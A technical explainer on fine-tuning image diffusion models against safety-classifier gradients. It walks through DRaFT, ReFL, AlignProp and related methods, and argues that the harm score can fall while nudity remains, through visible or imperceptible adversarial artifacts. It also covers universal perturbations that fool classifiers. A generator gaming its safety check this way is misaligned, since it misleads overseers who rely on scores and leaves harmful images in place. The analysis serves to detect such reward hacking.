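# Adversarial artifacts from fine-tuning image generators on safety-classifier gradients

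## What are a diffusion model, a safety classifier and an adversarial example?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Imagen are examples. Developers train these models on broad collections of images from the internet, some of them sexual or violent, and the models can reproduce such material. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* that this can happen even when the prompt does not ask for it.

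One remedy is to fine-tune the generator (train it further) using the output of a safety classifier, a model that scores how likely an image is to be harmful. The classifier is usually a neural network too, so one can calculate how to change each pixel to lower the harm score, and then how to change each weight in the generator to produce such pixels. A score that allows this calculation is called a differentiable reward. Here the reward is the harm score with its sign flipped, so a lower harm score gives a higher reward. ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp are the main methods that train a generator this way.

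Suppose a team fine-tunes an image generator using a nudity classifier's gradients to lower the classifier's score. Before training, the generator's images for a set of risky prompts score 0.8 on average, where 1 means near-certain nudity. After a few thousand updates, the average is 0.1. The lower score doesn't by itself show that the nudity is gone, because the training was designed to lower that score. The generator may now draw clothed people. It may also draw the same naked people with an odd skin texture that the classifier scores as if it were cloth. Or the images may look the same as before but contain a pattern, too faint to see, that lowers the classifier's output.

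In the last case, anyone who opened one of the images would notice the nudity at once, though they could not see why the score was low. The worry is therefore mostly about scale, because a team that trains on thousands of prompts will look at a few dozen pictures and otherwise rely on the scores.

### From noise to image

To train a diffusion model, developers take real images, add noise to them, and have the network predict the noise. In the notation of Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, the paper that introduced DRaFT, the noisy version of a clean image $x_0$ at step $t$ is

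$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon, \qquad \sigma_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_t^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise. At small $t$ the factor $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 and the image is nearly clean; at the last step $T$ it is close to 0 and almost nothing but noise remains. The network, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$, receives the noisy image, the prompt $c$ and the step number, and returns its estimate of the noise.

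Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise $x_T$ and works down to $x_0$. In the widely used DDIM sampler, which Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, introduced, each step has two parts. The sampler first removes all the noise that the network predicts, which gives a guess at the finished picture:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\alpha_t}.$$

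It then adds the predicted noise back at the next step's slightly lower level: $x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$. (Song and colleagues write $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ for the quantity that Clark and colleagues write as $\alpha_t$.) Clark and colleagues use 50 such steps.

Standard DDIM adds no new randomness during sampling, so the same starting noise and prompt always produce the same picture. The team with the nudity score can therefore run the old and new weights from identical noise and compare the two pictures side by side.

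The one-step predicted clean image, $\hat{x}_0$, is available at every step, and some methods score it without waiting for the final picture. Its accuracy depends on the step because any error in the predicted noise is multiplied by $\sigma_t/\alpha_t$, which is about 10 when $\alpha_t$ is 0.1 and about 0.5 when $\alpha_t$ is 0.9. Early predictions are therefore poor, and Clark and colleagues describe them as blurry and unlike the images on which ordinary classifiers were trained. But Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, score these intermediate predictions for sexual and violent content and report that the signal is reliable enough to steer generation before it finishes.

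The prompt guides the denoising network through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. For each location in the developing image, the network computes a weighted average of those vectors, with larger weights on the vectors that match that location better. This happens at every step, so the prompt affects the layout early on and the details later.

### Latents, the decoder and LoRA

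Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which denoises a compressed version of an image instead of its pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) proposed this design to reduce the computation needed for training and sampling. The first step is to train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the encoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. The diffusion model then works only on latents, and the finished latent goes through the decoder once. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, a 512 by 512 colour image (786,432 numbers) corresponds to a 64 by 64 latent with four channels (16,384 numbers). For such a model, every $x$ in the formulas above is a latent. A safety classifier that expects pixels has to come after the decoder, so training on its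 score requires passing the gradient back through the decoder as well.

Rombach and colleagues justify the compression with the observation that most of the bits in a digital image encode details nobody can perceive. The autoencoder strips these out and leaves the diffusion model to learn what the picture is about. It's tempting to infer that a latent model has nowhere to hide an imperceptible pattern. I don't

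 think that follows. The argument concerns what the encoder throws away from photographs, whereas the decoder still has to fill in every pixel, and a small nudge to the latent shifts a great many pixels slightly. How freely a generator can shape those shifts is something only experiments can settle.

Most fine-tuning of this kind does not touch all of the generator's weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes them and trains small added matrices. Where a layer of the original network computes $h = W_0 x$, the adapted layer computes

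$$h = W_0 x + BAx,$$

with $W_0$ fixed and only $A$ and $B$ open to training. The saving comes from the narrow inner dimension that $A$ and $B$ share, which Clark and colleagues set to 8 in their small experiments and 32 in their large ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an inner dimension of 8 means 16,000 trainable numbers in place of a million. One can also multiply $BA$ by a factor between 0 and 1 afterwards and so turn the fine-tuning down without training again.

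Clark and colleagues attach LoRA only to the denoising network and leave the text encoder and decoder unchanged, so any pattern their fine-tuning adds to the pictures has to pass through the latent and the original decoder.

### What a safety classifier returns

The last layer of a typical classifier produces a logit, a number $\ell$ that can take any value. The logistic function turns it into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$. A logit of 2 gives about 0.88, a logit of 0 gives 0.5, and a logit of −2 gives about 0.12. Whoever deploys the classifier picks a threshold and treats every image with a probability above it as harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, moving the logit from 0.2 to −0.2 changes the classification from harmful to harmless, although the probability only falls from 0.55 to 0.45.

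Han and Lee use two classifiers that are in real use. NudeNet is an open-source detector that locates exposed body parts in an image, with a confidence for each. OpenAI's moderation API is a hosted service that scores sexual content, violence and some other categories. Han and Lee train a small network to imitate a weighted average of the two, with a cut-off of 0.5. The choice of classifier limits what a falling score can mean. A generator whose images NudeNet never flags may still produce as much gore as before, because NudeNet only detects exposed body parts.

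Anyone can download NudeNet and compute gradients through it. The moderation API returns only scores, so a team could not backpropagate through it directly, but they could train a network to imitate it and backpropagate through that instead.

### Adversarial examples

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image $x$ that a classifier $f$ labelled correctly, chose a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that produced it:

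$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

The second condition keeps the result a valid image with $m$ pixel values. For every network and sample they studied, they found a changed image that was hard to tell from the original by eye. In one demonstration, they made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label unrelated photographs as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. Random noise is far less effective. Noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while the much weaker tailored changes left none.

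Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tied "imperceptible" to a number. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white, so a sensible classifier should give $x$ and $x + \eta$ the same label whenever no single pixel value moves by more than that. They write the condition as $\|\eta\|_\infty < \epsilon$, where the max norm $\|\eta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any one value (this $\epsilon$ is a bound and has nothing to do with the noise in a diffusion model). They also gave a recipe that needs only one gradient:

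$$\eta = \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $J$ is the classifier's training loss for the correct label $y$. Each pixel value moves by the same tiny amount, up or down, whichever raises the loss. A change the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image was enough to alter the label that GoogLeNet, another image classifier, gave to a photograph.

The choice of norm matters because a larger change under a given norm isn't always easier to see. Shifting every value in a 512 by 512 colour image by 1/255 of its range gives a change with a Euclidean length of about 3.5, which nobody will notice. Turning a single pixel from black to white has a length of only 1.7, but people may well spot it on a plain background. A tight max-norm bound is a good guarantee that a change is invisible, but some invisible changes can exceed any such bound, such as moving a picture sideways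 by one pixel.

Researchers also use the term "adversarial example" more loosely than its definition allows. Goodfellow and colleagues change the pixel values of handwritten digits by a quarter of their full range, reasoning that people can still read the digits. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) is stricter and excludes any image with visible modifications. The term "adversarial artifact" avoids this dispute because it covers any pattern, visible or not, that a fine-tuned generator adds to its images and that moves the classifier's score without a matching change in content.

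### Reward hacking and the three possible outcomes

Adversarial artifacts are one form of reward hacking. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, use that term for a reward score that rises without a corresponding improvement in perceptual quality. For a safety score, this means the score rises while the harmful content remains. Reward hacking happens because the reward only approximates what people want, and hard optimisation finds the cases where the approximation is bad. It can also take forms that are easy to see. When Clark and colleagues trained a generator on a score for aesthetic quality, it lost its variety and ended up producing nearly the same high-scoring picture over and over.

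When a generator's harm score falls, then, there are three things that may have happened to a given image.

The first is semantic change, in which the image depicts something else. Safety training is meant to produce this kind of change. For example, Clark and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the score of a classifier for NSFW ("not safe for work") images. For the prompt "swimsuit", the original model mostly drew people wearing swimsuits, while the fine-tuned model drew empty swimsuits laid flat. Clark and colleagues describe this result only briefly and give no measurements. Semantic change can also make a generator safe but useless, for example if it draws an empty field for every prompt.

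A visible artifact leaves the harmful content in place and adds something that a viewer can see and the classifier responds to. In the nearest published example, which is unrelated to safety, Clark and colleagues trained a generator so that ResNet-50, a standard object classifier, would label its pictures of bears, dogs and mice as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes and took on cat-like textures. By analogy, a generator trained against a nudity classifier might add fabric-like texture to bare skin, but no one seems to have reported this.

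An image with an imperceptible artifact looks the same as one without it, but the classifier gives it a lower score. There is no known published run in which a generator learned to fool an NSFW classifier this way. The evidence for taking the possibility seriously is indirect. Imperceptible changes to an image can alter a classifier's output, and direct fine-tuning trains the generator with the same sort of gradient that Goodfellow and colleagues used to find such changes.

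The boundaries are not sharp. A mouse with cat fur is arguably a different animal, so the fur could count as a change of content. For safety work, the more useful test is whether the image still contains what made it harmful. A single training run can also produce a mixture, with clothes on some figures, strange skin on others and no visible difference in the rest, and all of these would lower the average score.

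## How does the classifier's gradient reach the generator's weights?

Direct reward-gradient fine-tuning treats the generator, the decoder and the classifier as one long function. A prompt and some starting noise go in, a single score comes out, and calculus gives the effect of every trainable weight on that score. Clark and colleagues state the goal as the highest average reward over prompts and starting noise:

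$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\big[\, r(\mathrm{sample}(\theta, c, x_T),\, c)\,\big]$$

Here "sample" stands for the whole denoising run and $\theta$ for the LoRA matrices. When the reward is a safety classifier's score, that score is the only part of this formula that depends on what the picture shows.

The simplest safety reward is the negative logit, $r = -\ell$, which the formulas below use. The negative probability, $r = -p$, is another option, but it multiplies every gradient by $p(1-p)$. That factor is 0.25 at a logit of 0 and only about 0.0025 at a logit of 6, so the generator would learn least from the pictures that the classifier scores as most clearly harmful.

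### From the score back to the LoRA matrices

Write $v$ for the pixel values of the finished picture, which the decoder computes from the final latent $x_0$. The DDIM step from the previous section rearranges to

$$x_{t-1} = a_t x_t + b_t\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t), \qquad a_t = \frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}, \qquad b_t = \sigma_{t-1} - a_t \sigma_t,$$

and the chain rule then gives the gradient in full:

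$$\nabla_\theta r = -\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v}\;\frac{\partial v}{\partial x_0}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\prod_{s=1}^{t-1}\frac{\partial x_{s-1}}{\partial x_s}\right) b_t\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\partial \theta}.$$

The factor $\partial \ell/\partial v$ is the classifier's input gradient: how the logit changes with each pixel value.

The decoder's factor, $\partial v/\partial x_0$, converts the pixel gradient into a gradient on the latent. Small changes to a latent of 16,384 numbers can move the picture in at most 16,384 independent directions, far fewer than its number of pixel values. The conversion removes any part of the pixel gradient that lies outside those directions, so that part doesn't affect training. But 16,384 directions still leave a lot of room for adversarial patterns, and the decoder was not designed to exclude them.

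The sum has one term for each denoising step. A small change to the weights alters the noise that the network predicts at step $t$, which alters the next latent, and the product in brackets carries that alteration through all the steps that remain. Each factor in the product has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial x_{s-1}}{\partial x_s} = a_s \mathbf{I} + b_s\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_s,c,s)}{\partial x_s}.$$

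The $a_s$ term multiplies the alteration by a number and passes it on. The $b_s$ term accounts for how the network responds to its altered input, as a later step may reinforce an earlier change or remove it as if it were noise. Most of the methods below differ in how much of this product they keep.

Inside the network, the gradient reaches the LoRA layers. If $g$ is the gradient at the output of a layer with input $x$, the gradient for $B$ is $g(Ax)^\top$ and the gradient for $A$ is $B^\top g\, x^\top$. These gradients add up over every location in the latent, every denoising step included in backpropagation and every image in the batch, because all of them share the same two matrices.

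### One training step

In practice, software never writes out these large matrices. It starts with the score and multiplies backwards, one operation at a time. A single update in the simplest version of DRaFT goes as follows.

1. Draw a few prompts and some starting noise. Clark and colleagues use 4 pictures per update in their small experiments and 16 in their large ones.
2. Run all 50 denoising steps with the current LoRA weights. The product $BA$ is zero at the outset, so the first pictures are exactly those of the original model.
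3. Decode the final latent and shrink the picture to the size that the classifier accepts.
4. Compute the reward.
5. Go backwards through the classifier, the resizing, the decoder and the denoising steps, and collect the gradient $\nabla_\theta r$.
6. If the gradient is longer than a set limit, scale it down to that limit. This is gradient clipping.
7. Move the weights a small distance uphill, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla_\theta r$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

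Clark and colleagues repeat this 2,000 times in a small run, which takes about an hour and a half on four Google TPU v4 chips. They also shrink the LoRA weights slightly at each update, which pulls the generator back towards the original model.

*Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the resizing in item 3. The generator produces pictures at 512 by 512 pixels and the reward model scores them at 224 by 224, so the reward depends only on what remains after shrinking. For a larger generator, the paper shifts the picture by a random few pixels before shrinking it, so that the reward model doesn't always sample the same positions.

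Going backwards through 50 steps takes a lot of memory because it needs the network's intermediate values from every step. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which introduced AlignProp, estimates about a terabyte for a single picture with Stable Diffusion. Training only LoRA weights halves that. Gradient checkpointing, which stores a few values and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, brings it down to about 15 gigabytes but roughly doubles the computation per update.

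### Where DRaFT and ReFL cut the chain

Checkpointing makes it practical to compute the full gradient, but Clark and colleagues get better results by discarding most of it. They do this with a stop-gradient, which treats a value as a constant during the backward pass. This changes the weight update computed from an image but not the image itself, because the forward pass stays the same.

Plain DRaFT keeps all 50 terms of the sum. DRaFT-K places a stop-gradient on the latent that enters the $K$-th step from the end and keeps only the last $K$ terms. With $K = 1$ the whole product disappears. The last step ends at $\alpha_0 = 1$ and $\sigma_0 = 0$, so what remains is

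$$\nabla_\theta r = \frac{\sigma_1}{\alpha_1}\;\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v}\;\frac{\partial v}{\partial x_0}\;\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_1,c,1)}{\partial \theta}.$$

DRaFT-1 therefore asks only how the network should have removed the last trace of noise from a picture that was already almost finished.

DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") computes several gradients from each picture. Generating a picture takes 50 runs of the network, and DRaFT-1 computes a gradient through only the last one. DRaFT-LV takes the finished latent, treats it as fixed, adds fresh noise at the level of the last step, denoises it once more and scores the result. It repeats this with different noise and adds the gradients together, which averages out some of the randomness in the estimate. Clark and colleagues find that two extra noised copies make learning about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 for around 10% more computation.

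ReFL, which is slightly older than DRaFT, stops generating at a random step near the end. It computes the one-step prediction $\hat{x}_0$ there, scores that prediction, and sends the gradient back through that single step. Clark and colleagues choose among the last 20 of 50 steps, while *ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the last 10 of 40 is typical. Predictions this late are clear enough for an ordinary classifier to score. If ReFL always picked the last step, it would be the same algorithm as DRaFT-1.

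To compare these variants, Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a network that learned from people's choices between pairs of pictures. The table gives the average score on test prompts after 10,000 updates.

| Method | Steps that receive a gradient | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | none | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT-50 | all 50 | 0.3033 |
| DRaFT-30 | last 30 | 0.3116 |
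| DRaFT-10 | last 10 | 0.3431 |
| ReFL | one random late step | 0.3427 |
| DRaFT-1 | last step | 0.3467 |
| DRaFT-5 | last 5 | 0.3500 |
| DRaFT-LV | last step, with re-noised copies | 0.3536 |

The exact gradient of the objective gives the worst result of all the fine-tuned models, even with the same number of updates. A higher score here means only that the optimiser made more progress on the objective. In a safety run, it would not indicate whether the nudity had been removed.

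### Why the full gradient trains badly

The product of Jacobians can make the gradient very large. If each denoising step amplified a change by 10%, fifty steps would multiply it by about 117. Clark and colleagues measured the length of the gradient and found that it explodes as $K$ grows. Wu and colleagues found that it climbs rapidly from about $K = 15$.

Clipping the gradient helps, but not enough. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, DRaFT-50 trained much better with a very tight limit of 0.001 than with a limit of 1,000, while DRaFT-1 trained almost identically at every limit they tried. But clipping shortens the gradient without changing its direction, so if a few erratic terms dominate the sum, they still largely determine that direction.

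Clark and colleagues also found that the DRaFT-1 gradient is nearly at right angles to the DRaFT-K gradient once $K$ exceeds 30. This looks like a paradox, because a step at right angles to the true gradient shouldn't raise the reward, yet DRaFT-1 raises it faster than DRaFT-50 does.

The chain rule suggests a possible explanation, because the full gradient is a sum and the DRaFT-1 gradient is one of its terms. Suppose the other terms together are 50 times as long as the DRaFT-1 gradient and point in an unrelated direction. The angle between the DRaFT-1 gradient and the full gradient is then about 89 degrees, but a small step along the DRaFT-1 gradient still raises the reward. If this explanation is right, the full gradient contains a useful signal, but it is swamped by a much larger component that varies erratically from picture to picture. Clark and colleagues don't offer this explanation,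 and nobody seems to have tested it directly, but it fits what they report about gradient explosion and clipping.

### AlignProp's random cut

When Prabhudesai and colleagues used full backpropagation, they saw a different symptom. Their model collapsed within two training epochs and produced the same picture for every prompt. *Text2Stereo* (2025), which uses AlignProp to generate matching left-eye and right-eye views, also gives collapse as the reason for not using the full gradient.

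With a fixed cut, the early steps never receive a gradient, so AlignProp draws $K$ afresh for each update, uniformly between 0 and 50. The last step receives a gradient in about 98% of updates and the first in about 2%. On average, late steps still get far more weight, because the formula has no factor to compensate for how rarely early steps receive a gradient, although Prabhudesai and colleagues present the random cut as a remedy for the bias towards late steps.

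They report that the shortest chain did worst, which conflicts with the table above. On the same kind of preference reward, a fixed $K$ of 1 reached only 2.91 after 100 epochs, compared with 3.14 for a fixed $K$ of 10 and 3.30 for a random $K$. Their scale differs from the one in the table.

Wu and colleagues ran a comparison that was closer to neutral, although they were promoting their own method. They gave every method two hours on four A100 graphics processors and trained on a later version of the preference score. AlignProp reached 34.0, DRaFT-10 37.6, DRaFT-LV 39.0 and the better of two ReFL variants 39.4. These results agree with those of Clark and colleagues, but a fixed time budget favours methods with quick updates, and AlignProp's are slow. The safest conclusion is that short chains do better when computing time is limited. Whether they also do better in long runs probably depends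 on settings such as the learning rate and the clipping limit.

### Stopped gradients and shortcuts

Wu and colleagues wanted to reach the early steps without the explosion. Their method, DRTune, puts the stop-gradient on the network's input:

$$x_{t-1} = a_t x_t + b_t\, \epsilon_\theta(\mathrm{sg}(x_t), c, t),$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ marks a value that the backward pass treats as constant. The part of each Jacobian that runs through the network drops out, and only the plain number $a_s$ is left. Nothing erratic remains to multiply.

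For the DDIM sampler, one can work out what this leaves. Dividing each step by $\alpha_{t-1}$ and adding all the steps up gives the finished latent as a weighted sum of the noise predictions:

$$x_0 = \frac{x_T}{\alpha_T} - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\alpha_t} - \frac{\sigma_{t-1}}{\alpha_{t-1}}\right)\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t).$$

With stopped gradients, each step's weight in training equals the drop in $\sigma_t/\alpha_t$ during that step. Most of that drop happens while the image is still noisy, so nearly all of the weight goes to the early and middle steps, which DRaFT-1 excludes from the gradient.

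DRTune further saves computation by training only a few evenly spaced steps per update (5 out of 50 in the main experiments), with a random starting point, and by using ReFL's early stop. It scored 40.6 in the two-hour comparison, the highest of all the methods. When Wu and colleagues added the stopped gradient to older methods, full-chain DRaFT, which had failed to learn at all in their setup, began to learn. AlignProp needed only about half as many updates to reach a similar reward.

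Dou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look One Step*, arrive at nearly the same place from another direction. They start from parallel sampling, a technique that guesses all the latents at once and refines the guesses until they agree with one another. Differentiating only the last round of refinement removes the product of Jacobians. They then keep a single random step per update, so the gradient is

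$$\nabla_\theta r \approx -\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v}\;\frac{\partial v}{\partial x_0}\; w_t\, \frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\partial \theta},$$

with $t$ drawn at random from all the steps and $w_t$ a fixed number for each. They call the method Shortcut Diffusion Optimization, or SDO. For training weights it comes to the same thing as DRTune with one trained step and no early stop, although the derivation is different.

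In the paper's tests, the length of the SDO gradient stayed stable at every depth. SDO ran in about half the time of AlignProp and converged faster. Reward hacking still occurred when the generator was trained on an aesthetic score. It again lost variety and drifted towards a few high-scoring pictures.

Both methods lose accuracy because they ignore how later steps react to an earlier change. Dou and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ times the largest possible size of the shortcut gradient, where $\lambda$ measures how strongly the refinement rounds shrink differences between guesses. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the bound equals that largest size, so it is only useful if $\lambda$ is well below 0.5. They infer that $\lambda$ is small because parallel sampling settles within a few rounds, but they don't measure it.

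### Can the route carry an adversarial pattern?

The gradient passes through up to 50 denoising steps and, in some generators, a decoder. An experiment by Dou and colleagues suggests that it can still encode a delicate adversarial pattern, at least when there is no decoder. They left the weights alone and adjusted the starting noise of individual pictures, changing each value by at most 0.1, so that ResNet-50, the object classifier from the cat-texture experiment, would misclassify them.

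With the shortcut gradient, 96% of 1,179 pictures fooled the classifier, and the examples shown changed only slightly. Two methods that compute the gradient through the full chain succeeded about 52% of the time and changed the pictures more, by a standard measure of perceptual difference.

This result is far from a fine-tuned generator that fools a safety classifier. Dou and colleagues optimised the noise separately for each picture, whereas fine-tuning has to find one set of weights that works across prompts and starting noise. They also used a small generator that works directly on pixels, so the result doesn't show how much of the adversarial pattern a latent model's decoder would filter out. It does show that the denoising steps alone don't block adversarial changes, and that a method's stability in training has no bearing on whether its gradient leads to genuine changes rather than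 adversarial ones.

### Do last-step gradients only change fine detail?

DRaFT-1 takes its gradient only from the final denoising step, when the image is nearly complete, which might suggest that it can only adjust texture. If that were true, a generator trained this way against a nudity classifier would keep the bodies in its images and learn some surface pattern, and an adversarial artifact would be almost inevitable.

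Prabhudesai and colleagues took a generator trained with AlignProp and switched off its LoRA weights for ten steps at a time. The results suggest that the early steps mostly affect what the picture depicts and the late steps mostly affect fine detail.

The argument is flawed because the generator has no separate weights for the last step. The network receives the step number as an input, but it uses the same $A$ and $B$ at all 50 steps. When DRaFT-1 changes these weights to adjust the last step, it also alters the other 49, which determine the layout.

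Clark and colleagues tested whether the training had affected only the finish of the pictures. They started each run with the original weights and switched the LoRA weights on only for the last $M$ steps. If only the finish had been affected, a small $M$ would have been enough, but the pictures didn't change substantially until the LoRA weights were on for at least the last 10 to 20 of the 50 steps. They also ran the reverse test, with the LoRA weights on at the start and off afterwards, and again found that the early steps mattered.

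Sorokin and colleagues found much the same with ReFL. Their fine-tuned model had to run for at least half of the steps to produce high-quality pictures, and in one comparison it needed 30 of 40. They suggest that because the model generates the whole picture during training, it can make its improvements early, leaving little to improve in the last steps. Results from their variant, ImageReFL, support this. It trains mostly on partially noised real photographs, so the fine-tuned model has no early steps to change, and running it for 10 of 40 steps is enough for comparable quality.

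Last-step gradients can change the whole picture, but they do so indirectly, and their effect seems to be limited. Wu and colleagues trained generators to make pictures with mirror symmetry, which depends on overall layout. DRTune brought the asymmetry measure down to 0.06, while every other method stayed above 0.72. Wu and colleagues attribute this to DRTune's training of the early steps, but that can't be the full explanation, since AlignProp also sends some gradient to the early steps and did worst, at 0.78. Dou and colleagues found that training on the last step alone eventually became unstable and carried over poorly to earlier steps.

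All of these start-step tests used rewards for visual appeal. With a nudity classifier, the DRaFT-1 gradient would still indicate only how to retouch a nearly finished picture to lower its harm score. The shared weights could turn that into clothing or into a surface pattern, depending on the run. Clark and colleagues' switch is an easy way to tell which happened. If the harm score falls just as far when the LoRA weights act only in the last two steps, the generator is almost certainly not drawing different scenes, because the layout is fixed by then.

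## Why can the safety score improve while the image content stays the same?

The classifier's gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the pixels lowers the harm score fastest. The calculation doesn't account for what a person would see. To put clothes on a naked figure, a generator has to change tens of thousands of pixel values by large amounts. If a faint pattern lowers the score just as much with a far smaller total change, the gradient will mostly point towards the pattern. Ordinary classifiers are sensitive to many such patterns, which usually don't resemble anything recognizable.

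Goodfellow and colleagues show this with a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the pixel values, turned into a probability) that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. If no pixel may change by more than a set amount, the most damaging change follows the signs of the model's weights. Seen as an image, those signs have no recognisable connection with 3s or 7s. Yet changing the images this way by a quarter of the pixel range raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A change that large is easy to see, but these images have only 784 pixels, and larger images need much smaller changes.

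### A linear example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a nudity classifier's logit is a weighted sum of its inputs, $\ell = w^\top v + b$. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Let the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.005, and take a picture with a harm logit of 2, which is a probability of 0.88. Now move every value by 1/255 of its range, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Every term in the sum falls, and the logit changes by

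$$\Delta \ell = -\frac{1}{255}\sum_i |w_i| = -\frac{150{,}528 \times 0.005}{255} \approx -2.95.$$

The new logit is about −0.95 and the probability is 0.28, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 now passes the picture. No pixel value has changed by more than one step of an 8-bit image.

If the signs are random instead, the terms mostly cancel. For weights of equal magnitude, the logit typically moves by $(0.005/255)\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.008, which is roughly 390 times less. The ratio is the square root of the number of values, so it grows with resolution. Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography" because a linear model responds only to the part of the image that lines up with its weights, however large the rest is.

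In the same example, the shortest Euclidean distance from the picture to the decision boundary, where the logit is zero, is $|\ell|/\|w\|$, or about 1. The picture has a length of around 190 if its values are typically near 0.5, so a change of about half a percent in the right direction is enough to reach the boundary.

An accurate classifier can still have directions that change its score while barely changing the image's content. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) treats the case where the classifier and the truth are both linear functions, with weights $w$ and $\bar{w}$. If the angle $\varphi$ between $w$ and $\bar{w}$ is large, adversarial examples exist even for pictures that lie further from the classifier's boundary than from the true one. A step of length $d$ against $w$ changes the classifier's logit by $-d\|w\|$ but the true one by only $-d\|\bar{w}\|\cos\varphi$,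 where $\cos\varphi$ is 0.09 at an angle of 85 degrees. Training doesn't rule out such an angle, because natural images vary strongly in only some directions and the training data hardly constrain the weights in the others.

Real classifiers are not linear, so the numbers above shouldn't be applied to them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation and found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network bends more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the explanation. But Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a network's logits along an adversarial direction and found long, nearly straight stretches. These results can both hold if the bends are frequent but slight. The dispute matters less for fine-tuning,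 because training takes thousands of small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one, so the classifier only needs to be roughly linear over a single step.

### From one picture to a whole generator

An adversarial example works on one picture, but fine-tuned weights have to lower the score on pictures from new prompts and new starting noise. Fine-tuning can therefore lower the score without changing the content only if the same pattern, or the same rule for making patterns, works on many pictures.

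The best precedent comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. They looked for one fixed pattern $v$, small enough to be nearly invisible, that changes the label of most images $x$ when added to them:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\hat{k}(x)$ is the label that the classifier gives to $x$, $\xi$ limits the size of the pattern and $1-\delta$ is the share of images that it should fool. They computed a pattern for each of six well-known networks from 10,000 images and tested it on 50,000 others. With no value changed by more than 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the patterns changed the label of between 78% and 94% of the new images. In a comparison at equal Euclidean length on one network, CaffeNet, the universal pattern fooled 85% and random patterns 10%.

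This happens because similar directions change the classifier's decision for different images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest route across the decision boundary for many images and found that these routes lie mostly in a space with few dimensions. A random pattern drawn from just 100 of those dimensions fooled nearly 38% of new images, almost four times as many as an unrestricted random pattern of the same length. A pattern made for one network also fooled each of the others on 39% to 74% of images, so a second safety classifier may share some of the first one's weaknesses.

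A fine-tuning run goes through enough images to find something like a universal pattern. Clark and colleagues use 8,000 images in their small runs and 160,000 in their large ones, while 500 were enough to find a universal pattern that fooled one network, GoogLeNet, on more than 30% of new images. No special algorithm seems necessary. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) found universal patterns with a simple optimisation method that was 13 times faster than the standard one. Their patterns cut the accuracy of several networks to below 20%.

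Fine-tuning averages gradients over a batch, which also favours what the pictures' gradients have in common, because the parts that differ tend to cancel. The common parts can include changes to real content, such as adding clothes, if that would lower the score of every picture in the batch.

In these experiments, the pattern is a fixed array of numbers. Two papers come closer to fine-tuning because they store the pattern in a network's weights. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) trains a generative network whose output fools a classifier when added to clean images, and reports that this works better than earlier universal attacks. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) also trains a generator, using a "fooling loss" that rewards it for misleading the classifier.

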